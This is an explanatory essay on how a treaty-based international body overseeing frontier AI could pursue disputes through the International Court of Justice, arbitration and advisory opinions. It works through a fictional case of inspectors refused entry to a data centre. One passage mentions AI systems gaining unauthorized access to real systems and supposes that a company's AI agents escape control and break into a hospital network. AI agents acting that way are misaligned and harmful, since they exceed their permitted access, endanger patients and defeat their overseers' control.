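# How an International Body Overseeing Frontier AI Could Bring and Resolve Disputes

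## The oversight body and the disputes it would face

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, and several governments and researchers want a treaty-based international organization to supervise that work, roughly as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) supervises civilian nuclear material. No such body exists as of December 2026. If states create one, it will have disputes with members that keep its inspectors out and with companies whose secrets it handles. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague, the principal court of the United Nations, hears lawsuits only between states, so the body could neither sue nor be sued there. Its other options would depend largely on what its founders write into the treaty, so they need to decide how to handle disputes before the first one arises.

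### What governments have proposed

The official proposal closest to an oversight body is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched on 21 September 2026. The signatories want companies to test their models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Twenty-two leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission signed at the launch (Finland's president and prime minister both signed), and others can still join. Neither the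 United States nor China was on the launch list (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

The call uses the cautious verb "explore", binds nobody, sets up no agency and leaves the thresholds undefined. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), but that comparison goes much further than the text he signed. The IAEA sends inspectors to sites that states have agreed by treaty to open. The call's phrase "enable verification" could mean inspections of that kind or the publication of a testing manual.

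UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call the same day. In November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, he urged member states to establish a multilateral framework for AI risks by 2027, with independent and credible oversight, The Brussels Times reported. The UN already has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, thinks the UN's current initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation. In the Paris declaration of 9 November, governments, researchers and some of the biggest AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*).

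Some critics think the whole approach is too slow. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil-rights organization, objected in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate while the companies carry on. He would rather the EU and the US government enforced existing laws, including those against computer intrusion, and threatened executives with prison. He is probably right that an agreement would take years, but domestic enforcement doesn't let one government check what happens inside another's data centres. An international inspectorate would make those checks possible.

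China already has a treaty, though for a different sort of organization. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The treaty needs three ratifications to enter into force, and Russia's government has since accepted it by decree. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), from the Russian business site Клерк.ру, says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and names no third ratifying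 state. It is therefore unclear whether WAICO legally exists yet.

Even if it does, WAICO is not an oversight body in the sense of the Finnish and Norwegian call. In Magliveras' article-by-article account, its functions include matching supply with demand among members, building capacity, and aligning national strategies and technical standards. One of its stated purposes is to address AI risks collectively, but none of the functions he lists involves inspection. It has two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. The Council decides by consensus or, failing that, by two-thirds of the members present and voting. A member may leave on a year's notice.

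Jianyun Huang, a researcher at Sun Yat-sen University's law school, proposes a much stronger organization under the same name in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). It would set binding standards for high-risk AI and monitor compliance, partly on the model of the IAEA's on-site inspections. States would begin with a framework convention and add protocols as agreement grew, because the IAEA's statute took many years to conclude and its members often deadlock. (A draft agreement on superintelligence that researchers published in 2025 is another strong design, but no state has signed it.) Both the WAICO treaty and Huang's proposal confine the organization to civilian AI, and Huang would leave military uses to separate treaties. This limit could lead to disputes, because a state that wants to keep inspectors out could claim that its AI is military.

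The United States opposes such a body. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected global regulation by an international body and urged governments to build their own expertise and institutions, with international cooperation limited to sharing best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). At the same meeting, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulatory frameworks, and France's foreign minister wanted an international one. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, called for better evaluation and verification systems. The American position matters more than most because a treaty binds only the states that join it, and Anthropic and its rival OpenAI are both American companies. If the United States didn't join, the body would have no right to inspect either company there. It would also have few disputes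 with the United States, which would have no obligations to it.

### What a treaty would create

States create a treaty-based organization by negotiating and signing a treaty, which each then ratifies under its own constitution. Once enough states have ratified it, the treaty takes effect and establishes the organization and its organs, usually a council or assembly in which members vote and a secretariat with permanent staff. An oversight body would also need inspectors and a rule requiring members to let them in.

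Founders normally give such an organization legal personality, which is the capacity to hold rights and duties and to make claims in its own name. Under national law, this lets the organization rent an office, hire staff and sign contracts. Under international law, it lets the organization enter into agreements and complain to a government that has wronged it. Without legal personality, every complaint would belong to the members, who would have to decide among themselves which of them should make it.

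The leading authority on whether an international organization can bring claims is an ICJ advisory opinion of April 1949, *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations*. In September 1948 gunmen in Jerusalem had killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The UN General Assembly asked the Court whether the UN could itself claim compensation from the responsible government, or whether only the victims' home countries could. The UN Charter had no article on this. The Court reasoned that the political duties and dangerous missions the UN's members had given it made sense only if it was a legal person separate from them. Although the UN was not a state, it had rights of its own and could bring claims to defend them. The judges agreed unanimously that the UN could claim for damage to itself. They decided by eleven votes to four that it could also claim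 for harm to its agents, who had to be able to rely on its protection during such missions. An AI oversight body could make much the same argument if police detained one of its inspectors at a data centre.

The Court held that an organization's rights depend on the purposes and functions that its founding documents state or imply and that practice has developed. A body with a duty to inspect can therefore claim more implied powers than one that only writes standards. Claims against non-members raise a further problem. Israel, the state from which the UN meant to claim, had not yet joined. The Court reasoned that the fifty founding states represented the vast majority of the international community and could create a legal person that non-members also had to recognize. An AI body with twenty members would have weaker grounds for relying on that reasoning, and lawyers still disagree over how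 widely it applies.

The Court's definition of the capacity to bring a claim matters more for an oversight body. The Court meant the ability to use the ordinary methods of international law: protest, a request for an inquiry, negotiation, and a request to put the dispute before an arbitral tribunal or before the ICJ "in so far as this may be authorized by the Statute". The Statute, the treaty that governs the ICJ, allows only states to bring lawsuits there. The UN wrote to the Israeli government, which paid the compensation in 1950. Had Israel refused, no court could have heard the claim, even though the UN had the right to bring it.

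A treaty clause stating that "the organization shall have legal personality" would make an AI body a possible claimant, but would not give any court jurisdiction over its claims. International courts and tribunals have jurisdiction, the power to decide a case, only where the parties consent to it. The treaty would therefore need a separate article in which the members accept the jurisdiction of a named court or tribunal in advance.

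### Four kinds of dispute

Courts differ in whom they admit, so this section sorts the likely disputes by their parties. In three of the four kinds below, at least one party is an international organization. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, has a project on such disputes, the subject of Reinisch's *Second report on the settlement of disputes* (2024). The other kind is a dispute between two states, which the ICJ was created to hear.

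Some disputes would be between the body and a member state. Suppose the treaty requires members to report every data centre above a certain amount of computing power, and the body learns from chip sales that one member has left a large site off its list. The body would want the state to correct its declaration and then allow a visit. Only the state can do these things, and a payment would not be an adequate substitute for either.

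A member state might bring a case against the body itself. Suppose the body's evaluators conclude that a company's new model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold, and its council orders the company's home state to block the release. The state replies that the test was faulty, or that the council had no power to give such an order. It wants the decision annulled quickly because its company is losing customers to competitors abroad.

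**One member state may bring a claim against another.** For example, a company in one state loses control of its AI agents, and they break into a second state's hospital network. Such a case is easy to imagine, since the leaders who signed the September call had seen recent cases of AI systems gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems. The injured state claims that the first state failed to supervise the company as the treaty required. The oversight body is not a party to the dispute, although it may hold the best evidence.

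**A developer or an employee** might bring a claim against the body. For example, an inspector might copy a company's model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained AI system, onto an unsecured laptop, and thieves might then steal them. Or the body might dismiss one of its own evaluators after she complains that her managers buried a test result. These claimants may have the clearest losses of anybody, but they may also have the fewest places to bring a claim, because they are not states and the body will usually have immunity from suit in national courts.

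Real incidents will rarely stay within one of these kinds. One refusal at one gate can produce all four, as the following case does.

### The worked dispute

The states, company and treaty in this case are fictional. States A and B are members of the oversight body. The treaty prohibits AI training runs above a set size unless the body has approved them, and it requires members to admit inspectors to data centres. It exempts military sites but does not specify who decides whether a site is military.

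On day 1, inspectors arrive at a data centre in State A, and the guards refuse them entry. The body suspects that a prohibited training run is under way and estimates that the run will finish on day 90. State A answers that the site is military and therefore exempt. State B wants action before the run ends. The developer that operates the data centre says inspectors leaked its trade secrets after an earlier visit to another of its sites, and it wants compensation.

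Nobody outside State A knows who is right. The body has a suspicion but no proof, because the evidence is inside a site it cannot enter. State A may be telling the truth, since armed forces can rent space in a commercial data centre and the same chips can do military and commercial work on the same day. The developer's grievance may also be genuine, even though it helps State A.

The ninety days matter more than anything else in the case, because a training run ends in a set of files that whoever holds them can copy to machines in other places. A judgment on day 400 that the run was illegal might bring an apology or a penalty, but it could not be relied on to get every copy back. The body and State B therefore need an order that opens the gate or pauses the run before day 90. State A can get what it wants without winning any argument if the dispute lasts three months.

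| Dispute | What a judge would have to decide | What the claimant wants, and by when |
|---|---|---|
| Body against State A | Is the site military, and who decides that? | Entry or a pause before day 90 |
| State A against the body | Did the body exceed its powers by demanding entry, or by declaring State A in breach? | Annulment of the decision; no fixed deadline |
| State B against State A | Is State A allowing a prohibited run to go ahead? | A halt before day 90 |
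| Developer against the body | Did inspectors leak its secrets, and must the body pay? | Compensation; no fixed deadline |

The military question matters in the first three disputes but not in the fourth, because the body could be right about the gate and still owe the developer money. A tribunal with jurisdiction over one of these disputes would not automatically have jurisdiction over the others. The ICJ, for instance, could at most hear State B's case against State A, and only if both states had consented.

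## Why the International Court of Justice hears only states

Under Article 34(1) of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, "only states may be parties in cases before the Court," without exception. No organization can sue or be sued there, even if everyone involved agrees. An international organization can still send the judges information about a case between states, and some UN organs and agencies can ask them for legal advice.

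### Where the rule came from

In February 1920 the Council of the League of Nations appointed ten lawyers to draft a statute for the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor. That statute also had an Article 34, which limited parties to "States or Members of the League of Nations". League members were named separately to include those such as India, which was not yet independent.

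Suedi (2025), in *The Individual in the Law of the International Court of Justice*, recounts from the ten lawyers' records that they argued mostly about private individuals. Two wanted to let individuals bring cases. One, the French professor Albert de Lapradelle, worried about people who sign a contract with a state and then find that its courts won't hear them. The other eight refused. Some held that only states were legal persons in international affairs, and the British member, Lord Phillimore, said that no state would ever let a private person sue it. Suedi thinks they refused in order to protect state sovereignty and that nothing else compelled them to. The Treaty of Versailles had just allowed citizens of the Allied powers to claim compensation from Germany in their own names.

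When governments founded the UN in San Francisco in 1945, they kept the old rule that only states could be parties before the Court. Reinisch traces this rule to the belief that states were the only subjects of international law. The Court gave up that belief in its 1949 Bernadotte opinion. In 1995, Robert Jennings, a former judge of the Court, called the exclusion of international organizations an anomaly.

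Governments have kept the rule anyway. Paul Szasz, a UN legal expert whom Suedi quotes, thought they restrict access to the Court because they prefer to control how international law is made. This explains the rule better than it justifies it, but a campaign to change the rule would have to overcome the same preference.

### Party, access and consent

Article 34 is one of three rules that can stop a case, and people often confuse them. Article 34 governs what kind of entity may be a party, Article 35 governs which states have access to the Court, and Article 36 governs consent, meaning whether the states in the dispute have agreed that the Court may decide it.

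Access to the Court is rarely a problem for states today. Article 35 opens the Court to every party to its Statute, and all 193 UN members are parties automatically. Other states can use the Court on conditions that the Security Council sets. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is outside the UN, but the Court probably wouldn't need to consider Article 35 in its case. Article 34 allows only states to be parties to cases, and most governments don't recognize Taiwan as a state.

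Consent stops far more cases. The drafters of 1920 expected the Permanent Court to have compulsory jurisdiction, and governments would not accept it. Some governments tried again in the 1940s and failed, as the Court's then president recalled in a speech to a UN committee, Donoghue (2023), in *What Lies Ahead for the International Court of Justice?*. A state can give its consent in four ways:

- It can sign a special agreement with its opponent to submit one existing dispute.
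- It can join a treaty with a compromissory clause, an article that sends future disputes under that treaty to the Court.
- It can make a general declaration under Article 36(2), which covers future disputes with any other state that has made one.
- It can agree after another state has already filed a case against it.

Compromissory clauses, which let the parties to a treaty take disputes about it to the Court, are now the main basis for bringing cases there. Donoghue said that in October 2023 applicants relied on a particular treaty's clause or optional protocol in about two-thirds of the eighteen pending lawsuits. A 2014 study found that about 40 percent of the Court's cases up to then were based on treaties. An AI treaty with such a clause would fit this trend.

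All three rules hindered Yugoslavia's challenge to the 1999 NATO bombing. Yugoslavia could not sue NATO, because NATO is an organization, so it sued ten of NATO's members separately. The Court dismissed the cases against the United States and Spain within weeks because both had excluded the ICJ clause of the Genocide Convention when they joined it, and so had not consented to the Court's jurisdiction. It dismissed the other eight in December 2004, without ruling on whether the bombing was lawful, because Yugoslavia had not been a UN member when it filed and so had no access to the Court.

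Even if states repealed Article 34(1), organizations would still need the consent of the state they wanted to sue. At the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, for example, individuals can sue a state only if it has separately agreed to such suits. By Suedi's count, eight of the thirty states party to the court's founding protocol have agreed. Reinisch expects organizations to have the same difficulty getting consent at the ICJ, and says states would have to pair any amendment with new treaty clauses accepting the Court's jurisdiction.

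### Which leading AI states have consented

*Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction* (Karsu, 2026) reports that Iceland made a general declaration accepting the Court's compulsory jurisdiction on 26 February 2026, bringing the total to seventy-five states. That is fewer than two in five UN members. Among the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom has a declaration in force.

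| State | General declaration | Exclusions and treaty clauses |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Made in 1946; notice of withdrawal in October 1985, effective April 1986 | Refuses the ICJ clauses of the Genocide Convention (1988) and the racial discrimination convention (1994) unless it consents to the specific case |
| China | The previous government made one in 1946; Beijing disowned it in December 1972 | Excluded the ICJ clauses of the conventions on racial discrimination (1981), genocide (1983) and torture (1988) |
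| United Kingdom | In force; current text from February 2017 | Excludes Commonwealth disputes and most nuclear weapons disputes |
| France | Withdrawn in January 1974 | Joined the Genocide Convention without excluding its ICJ clause |
| Russia | None | The Soviet Union dropped its exclusions from six human rights treaties in 1989 |
| Germany | Made in April 2008 | Excludes disputes over military deployments abroad and military use of German territory |
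| Japan | Made in 1958 | Has excluded disputes over living resources of the sea since October 2015 |
| Canada | Narrowed in August 2023 | Requires six months' written notice before a suit |
| South Korea | None | |

Several of these dates fall soon after a lawsuit. Australia and New Zealand sued France in 1973 over its nuclear tests in the Pacific, and France ended its declaration the following January. Nicaragua sued the United States in 1984 for supporting armed rebels. The Court found that it had jurisdiction that November, and the United States gave notice eleven months later that it was ending its declaration. Japan lost a case about Antarctic whaling in 2014 and excluded such disputes from its declaration the next year.

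Britain made its change after winning a case. The Marshall Islands sued it in 2014 for failing to negotiate nuclear disarmament, and the Court dismissed the claim in October 2016. Four months later, *International Court of Justice* (Duncan, 2017), a minister's written statement to Parliament, announced the new declaration and mentioned the case. According to Inside Story, an Australian magazine, the new terms let the Court rule on a nuclear disarmament dispute with Britain only if all five nuclear-armed states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty take part in the case. Duncan argued that nobody could sensibly judge Britain's conduct on disarmament in isolation. A government with a large AI industry could make the same argument about a race to build more powerful models, and copy the condition. No state could then sue that government over AI under its general declaration as long as the United States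 and China declined to take part.

Canada requires six months' notice of a case, which gives it time to settle the dispute or withdraw its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction before the case begins. *Compulsory in Name Only* (Penny, 2026) treats Canada's reservations, taken together, as an effective withdrawal. Britain can withdraw faster, because it accepts the Court's jurisdiction only until it gives notice to the contrary (International Court of Justice, *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland*, 2017). Colombia, which the United Nations lists among the states whose declarations have ended, withdrew on 5 December 2001. Nicaragua sued it the next day, and had to rely on a regional treaty as well as Colombia's declaration.

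States with no general declaration may still accept the Court's jurisdiction under particular treaties, but the United States and China have often refused that too. A state can join a treaty without accepting its ICJ clause by making a reservation, a statement on joining that excludes a provision for that state. Both countries have done this with major human rights treaties. The United States has also withdrawn from jurisdiction it had once accepted. In March 2005, a year after losing a case about Mexican prisoners on death row, it left the protocol that had given the Court jurisdiction over consular disputes. In October 2018, days after Palestine sued it for moving its embassy to Jerusalem, it announced that it would leave the equivalent protocol on diplomatic relations. Both protocols were separate from the main treaties, so the United States could leave the Court's jurisdiction while remaining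 in the treaties themselves. An ICJ clause in the body of an AI treaty would be harder to escape, provided the treaty also banned reservations to that clause.

Governments sometimes accept the Court's jurisdiction after refusing it. The Soviet Union did so in 1989 for disputes under several human rights treaties, which later allowed Georgia and Ukraine to bring cases against Russia. Establishing jurisdiction was still difficult, and Georgia failed to do so.

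When an applicant has no prior consent to rely on, its case can proceed only if the other state agrees. At the start of September 2026, the Court announced that Vanuatu had tried to bring a case against France over two uninhabited Pacific islands, according to Reuters' *Vanuatu Tries to Raise Island Dispute with France to Top UN Court*. The Court sent the claim to the French government and said it would take no action unless France agreed. France agreed to such a case from the Republic of the Congo in 2003 and one from Djibouti in 2006, so Vanuatu had reason to file. But France has no deadline to respond.

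### Opening the Court to organizations

Under Article 69, states amend the Statute in the same way as the UN Charter. Two-thirds of the UN's members (129 of 193) must vote for the change in the General Assembly, and two-thirds must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. A permanent member can therefore block an amendment by not ratifying it. The Court may propose amendments under Article 70, but they go through the same procedure.

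Governments have amended the Charter three times, mainly to enlarge the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council. Each amendment took about twenty months to two and a half years to enter into force after the vote. Governments have never amended the Statute, and Suedi counts only two attempts to do so.

Proposals to admit organizations to the Court date back to at least 1968, when the International Law Commission put the subject on its list of possible projects. Most of the governments that replied to a 1971 UN survey were favourable. Between 1997 and 1999, a UN committee considered draft amendments from Guatemala and Costa Rica, then suspended the work. Costa Rica's version, which Reinisch reproduces, would have opened the Court to "States and public international organizations, so authorized by their constituent instruments". The International Law Association, a private body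 of lawyers, endorsed nearly the same wording in 2004. The founders of an AI oversight body could meet this condition by adding one sentence to their treaty.

James Crawford, an Australian lawyer who later became a judge of the Court, made the main argument for such a change. He thought an organization under the rule of law needed some final legal process through which it and its members could hold each other to account. The argument is a good one for an AI inspectorate, which would ask states to open their most valuable buildings to its staff. Some states would be more willing to agree if they could take the inspectorate to court.

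Donoghue was not convinced, and told the UN committee that much of the case law the Court had developed for states would be hard to transfer to disputes involving organizations. She gave no examples, but Article 31, for instance, lets a state with no judge of its own nationality on the bench choose one for the case, and an organization has no nationality. This seems to be a problem that careful drafting could solve rather than a reason to keep organizations out, especially since some other international tribunals already admit them.

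She did suggest a smaller amendment that would admit regional integration organizations, such as the European Union, in matters where their members have transferred powers to them. An AI oversight body would not qualify, because it would not be regional and would only check whether its members kept their promises, without being in charge of their AI policy.

Others doubt that organizations need the Court. In the International Law Commission's *Provisional summary record of the 3660th meeting* (2024), one member, Nilüfer Oral, concedes that organizations have limited access to the ICJ but denies that they lack ways to settle disputes in general. In her view, the evidence shows that they and their members prefer to negotiate. Another member, Fathalla, had argued earlier in the meeting that negotiation can leave the weaker side at a disadvantage, while judges and arbitrators treat the parties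 as equals. Both had little evidence, since only eleven states had answered the Commission's questionnaire. Oral's point is also weaker for an AI body than for most organizations. A dispute over an office lease can wait for a negotiated settlement, but negotiations over State A's training run could outlast the run itself, which will be over in ninety days.

Opponents also fear that new kinds of litigant would overwhelm the Court. It issued two judgments and eleven orders in 2011, and four judgments and some twenty-eight orders in 2022, while its permanent staff grew from 114 posts in 2010 to 117 in 2023. Suedi points to the European Court of Human Rights, where individuals have filed tens of thousands of applications. But there are far fewer international organizations than individuals, and most of them seldom have a dispute that would justify a lawsuit in The Hague.

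Suedi's objection to reopening the Statute at all is harder to answer. She argues that once governments start to amend it, they will raise other complaints, including those about the permanent members' veto. She is writing about access for individuals, but access for organizations would need the same procedure and ratifications. Given American opposition to an international AI regulator, the US Senate seems unlikely to give such a body the right to sue in The Hague.

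The Global Governance Forum's *Statute of The International Court of Justice* (2024) would go much further and rewrite the Charter as well. It would give the Court compulsory jurisdiction over legal disputes between UN members, unless they had already agreed to send the matter to another tribunal with binding powers. Organizations could ask the Court to review certain decisions of UN bodies but would have no general right to sue states. The plan would therefore solve State B's problem of consent, but the oversight body would still be unable to sue State A.

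Even Costa Rica's simpler amendment would be a roundabout way to help an AI body. It would need 129 ratifications, and State A would still have to consent to the Court's jurisdiction, most likely through a clause in the AI treaty. If the founders can persuade members to accept such a clause, they can name an arbitral tribunal in it instead, without amending the Charter. The Court would offer prestige and a permanent bench, but these advantages are not worth waiting for an amendment.

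### The worked dispute at the ICJ

Suppose the oversight body files an application against State A on day 2, asking the Court to declare that the guards must open the gate. The case would fail under Article 34(1) before anyone considered whether the site is military. The Court's staff already send private applicants a standard reply quoting the article, and the body could expect a similar one. State A would not have to send a lawyer. Even if State A agreed to the lawsuit, the case would still fail, because consent satisfies Article 36 but does not satisfy Article 34.

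The same rule prevents State A and the developer from suing the body at the ICJ, because a state cannot sue an organization there and a developer cannot sue anyone.

State B gets further because it is a state, and the Court is open to both countries if they belong to the UN. The case then depends on State A's consent. State B is in the strongest position if State A joined an AI treaty with an ICJ clause and made no reservation to that clause. The Court could then decide whether State A is breaking the treaty by letting a prohibited training run go ahead. If State A excluded the clause when it joined, the case fails under Article 36, as Yugoslavia's case against the United States did.

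Without a usable clause, State B would have to rely on general declarations, which both states would need to have made. State A could also invoke any limit in State B's declaration, since each side accepts the Court only as far as the other does. An exclusion like Germany's might cover State A's claim that the site is military, depending on the exclusion's wording. The judges would then have to consider the hardest question in the dispute to decide whether they could hear the case. A notice requirement like Canada's would be worse for State B. If State B gave notice on day 1, it could not sue until about day 180, three months after the training run had ended.

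If State A has accepted neither a clause nor general jurisdiction, State B can still file its application, as Vanuatu did, and wait to see whether State A agrees. State A needs only ninety days, so it has no reason to reply.

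## Asking the Court for an advisory opinion

An advisory opinion is the ICJ's answer to a legal question from an organ that has permission to ask one. The UN's claim over Count Bernadotte's death reached the Court this way. An advisory case has no parties, so Article 34(1) is no obstacle. An oversight body with permission could ask whether a member may keep its inspectors out, but the member could ignore the answer unless it had agreed by treaty to accept it.

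### From question to opinion

The International Court of Justice's *Request for Advisory Opinion* (2023) sets out the procedure. The requesting organ files a written question with any documents that help explain it, and the Court's registrar notifies every state with access to the Court. Within days the judges list the states and organizations likely to have useful information and give them a deadline for written statements. The judges may also invite written comments on those statements and hold a public hearing. They then deliberate and read the opinion in open court.

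States take part only if they want to. The United States sent a statement in a labour case in May 2024 and withdrew it in September 2025. Companies have no right to take part, so an AI developer would have to find a government willing to make its argument. If an international campaign group sends a statement on its own initiative, it is not added to the case file, although governments may cite it as they would any other publication.

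The question must be a legal one, but this requirement is easy to meet. Whether a treaty permits something is a legal question even if governments dispute the answer. The ICJ may still decline to answer for "compelling reasons", but it has never found any.

### Getting permission to ask

Under Article 96 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly and the Security Council may ask the Court for an advisory opinion on any legal question. Other UN organs and the UN's specialized agencies need the Assembly's authorization, and may ask only about legal questions within the scope of their activities. The United Nations (2024) counts nineteen bodies with this authorization: fifteen specialized agencies, three UN organs and one "related organization".

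An AI body could become a specialized agency, like the International Labour Organization (ILO) or the World Health Organization (WHO). Specialized agencies are independent organizations with their own treaties and members, and each has an agreement with the UN that the Assembly has approved. The ILO's agreement, from December 1946, allowed it to request advisory opinions. But the Charter created this status for economic, social, health and similar work, so it would not suit an inspectorate well if the inspectorate might have to report a member to the Security Council.

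The IAEA got its permission without becoming a specialized agency. On 14 November 1957 the Assembly approved an agreement with the new agency and, in a separate resolution that day, authorized it to request opinions on legal questions within the scope of its activities. Both texts are in the UN General Assembly's *Resolutions Adopted without Reference to a Committee* (1957). The Assembly excluded only questions about the agency's relations with the UN and the specialized agencies. Article 96 doesn't mention "related organizations", so the Assembly interpreted the Charter broadly. No court has considered this interpretation, because the IAEA has never asked for an opinion.

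The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a treaty clause is not enough to let a body ask the Court for an advisory opinion. Article XIV(5) empowers the main organs of the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants, to request opinions "subject to authorization from the General Assembly". The Assembly never gave the OPCW a standing authorization. Under the agreement in the UN General Assembly's *Cooperation between the United Nations and the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2001), the OPCW must submit each request to the Assembly, which decides whether it goes ahead. The United Nations notice of 2024 is consistent with this, since it lists only one related organization, presumably the IAEA, which has held its authorization since 1957.

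| Route | Who must agree, and how often | What the Court may be asked | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialized agency | The Assembly, once, after talks with the UN's Economic and Social Council | Legal questions within the body's activities | The status suits social and economic work better than inspection |
| Standing authorization, as for the IAEA | The Assembly, once | Legal questions within the body's activities | The body has to win the vote before its first dispute |
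| Permission for each request, as for the OPCW | The Assembly, every time | Legal questions within the body's activities | The accused state can lobby against each request |
| The Assembly asks the question itself | The Assembly, every time | Any legal question | The Assembly chooses the wording |

The IAEA's route, authorization by the General Assembly, looks best for an AI body. No state has a veto there, so the United States could not block the authorization alone, as it could an amendment to the Court's Statute. The founders should seek the authorization as soon as the treaty enters into force, before any member has a stake in a particular dispute.

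They also need to decide who inside the body can send the Court a question. If the council needs consensus, State A can block a question about its own conduct. A simple majority vote, with the states in the dispute abstaining, would prevent that.

Governments' statements stay confidential during the written stage, but the Court may publish them once the hearing opens. The IAEA agreed to give the Court information subject to the IAEA's own arrangements for protecting secrets. An AI body that held details of unreleased models would want the same terms.

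### Keeping the question within the mandate

Even an organization allowed to request advisory opinions can ask a question the Court won't answer. In May 1993 the WHO's assembly voted to ask whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would break international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The full question is in the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons in Armed Conflict* (1996). The WHO had good reason to be interested, since it had studied those effects and concluded that no health service could cope with even one bomb. The Court voted eleven to three not to answer, according to the United Nations' *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*.

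The Court accepted that the WHO had permission to ask for opinions and that the question was a legal one, but found that it did not arise within the scope of the WHO's activities. The WHO could study the health effects of nuclear weapons and prepare for them, but its power to do so didn't depend on whether using the weapons was lawful. The judges relied on the principle of speciality, under which an organization has only the powers that its members gave it for particular purposes, whereas a state has general powers. On the same day, they did answer a similar question from the General Assembly, which has no such limit.

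An AI organization with a mandate to "promote safe AI" might be unable to ask the Court whether a member's training run was lawful. It could train regulators and publish standards whatever the answer, so the question might fall outside its activities. China's WAICO has this problem, because inspection is not among its functions.

A sentence like this should pass the test: "The Organization shall verify whether each member complies with this Agreement, including its limits on training runs and its exemption for military sites, and shall decide on the measures that this Agreement provides for." Inspectors can't verify compliance without knowing what the treaty requires, so questions about its meaning arise directly from their work. If the sentence didn't name the military exemption, State A could argue that anything military was outside the body's competence, including the question of what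 counts as military. Even with the exemption named, the sentence rightly wouldn't let the body ask the Court whether autonomous weapons are lawful in war.

### Advice without consent

The Court may give an advisory opinion about a dispute even if a state involved has refused to go to court. Governments have complained about this for more than a century, but have succeeded only once, in a case about Eastern Carelia, a region on the border between Finland and Soviet Russia. Finland accused Russia of breaking promises of self-government for the region, and the Council of the League of Nations asked the Permanent Court for an opinion. Russia was not a League member and refused to take part. In July 1923 the judges declined to answer, because a reply would in substance have decided the dispute. They also doubted that they could establish the facts without Russia.

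The ICJ has confined that decision to its circumstances. In 1950 it explained that no state can prevent an advisory opinion, because the opinion advises the organ that requested it and binds no state. In 1975 Spain tried to prevent an opinion on Western Sahara. It had not agreed to go to court with Morocco over the territory, and Morocco had then helped persuade the General Assembly to request the opinion. The Court replied that Spain had accepted its advisory powers by joining the UN, and that the Assembly wanted guidance on its own decolonization work. It acknowledged that it might refuse in another case if answering would simply bypass a state's lack of consent.

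The Chagos Islands dispute tested that concession. Mauritius claimed the islands from Britain but could not sue, because Britain's declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction excludes disputes with Commonwealth countries. Mauritius therefore went to the General Assembly, which voted in June 2017 by 94 to 15, with 65 abstentions, to ask the Court about the islands' separation from Mauritius before independence. In February 2019 the judges held by thirteen votes to one that Britain had to end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible. The one dissenter, Judge Donoghue, thought the opinion got round Britain's refusal to let the Court judge the dispute.

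Later events support her, since the opinion became very hard to ignore even though it was not binding. In 2021 judges in a maritime boundary case between Mauritius and the Maldives treated Mauritius's sovereignty over the islands as following from the opinion, although Britain was not a party to that case either. In May 2025 Britain signed a treaty to hand the islands over.

State A would have a weaker objection than Britain had, because it would have joined a treaty that allowed the body to ask the Court what the treaty means, and the question would concern the body's own powers of inspection. A UN member that stayed out of the AI treaty could object more strongly, particularly if the question were about its own laboratories rather than what the treaty's members had promised each other. The other ground for the 1923 decision, missing facts, is a greater danger to an AI body because its evidence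 may be at a site its inspectors cannot enter.

### The right-to-strike opinion

The closest precedent for a question from an AI body is the International Labour Organization's (ILO) request about the right to strike. Its 1948 Convention No. 87 protects the freedom of workers and employers to organize but does not mention strikes. Committees that supervise ILO treaties had long held that the convention protected the right to strike, and employers' representatives disagreed. The argument deadlocked the organization from 2012, according to Mondaq's *International Court Of Justice Recognizes The Right To Strike*. In November 2023 the ILO's Governing Body, on which governments, employers and workers all vote, asked the Court for an urgent answer.

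On 21 May 2026, the International Court of Justice held in *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) that the convention protects the right to strike. The judges agreed unanimously to answer the question and decided the answer by ten votes to four, according to Orlando Advocate's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court*.

One participant had raised the consent objection in a new form, arguing that the Court would be deciding a dispute between employers and workers without their consent. The Court replied that the employers and workers had already tried to settle the matter in other ways. It also relied on Article 37 of the ILO's constitution, which says that disputes over the meaning of ILO treaties go to the ICJ "for decision", and said that no rule required the ILO to finish its internal procedures first. The founders of an AI body could copy that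 article. They should be careful about adding a duty to negotiate first, because a state that wanted to delay would use it.

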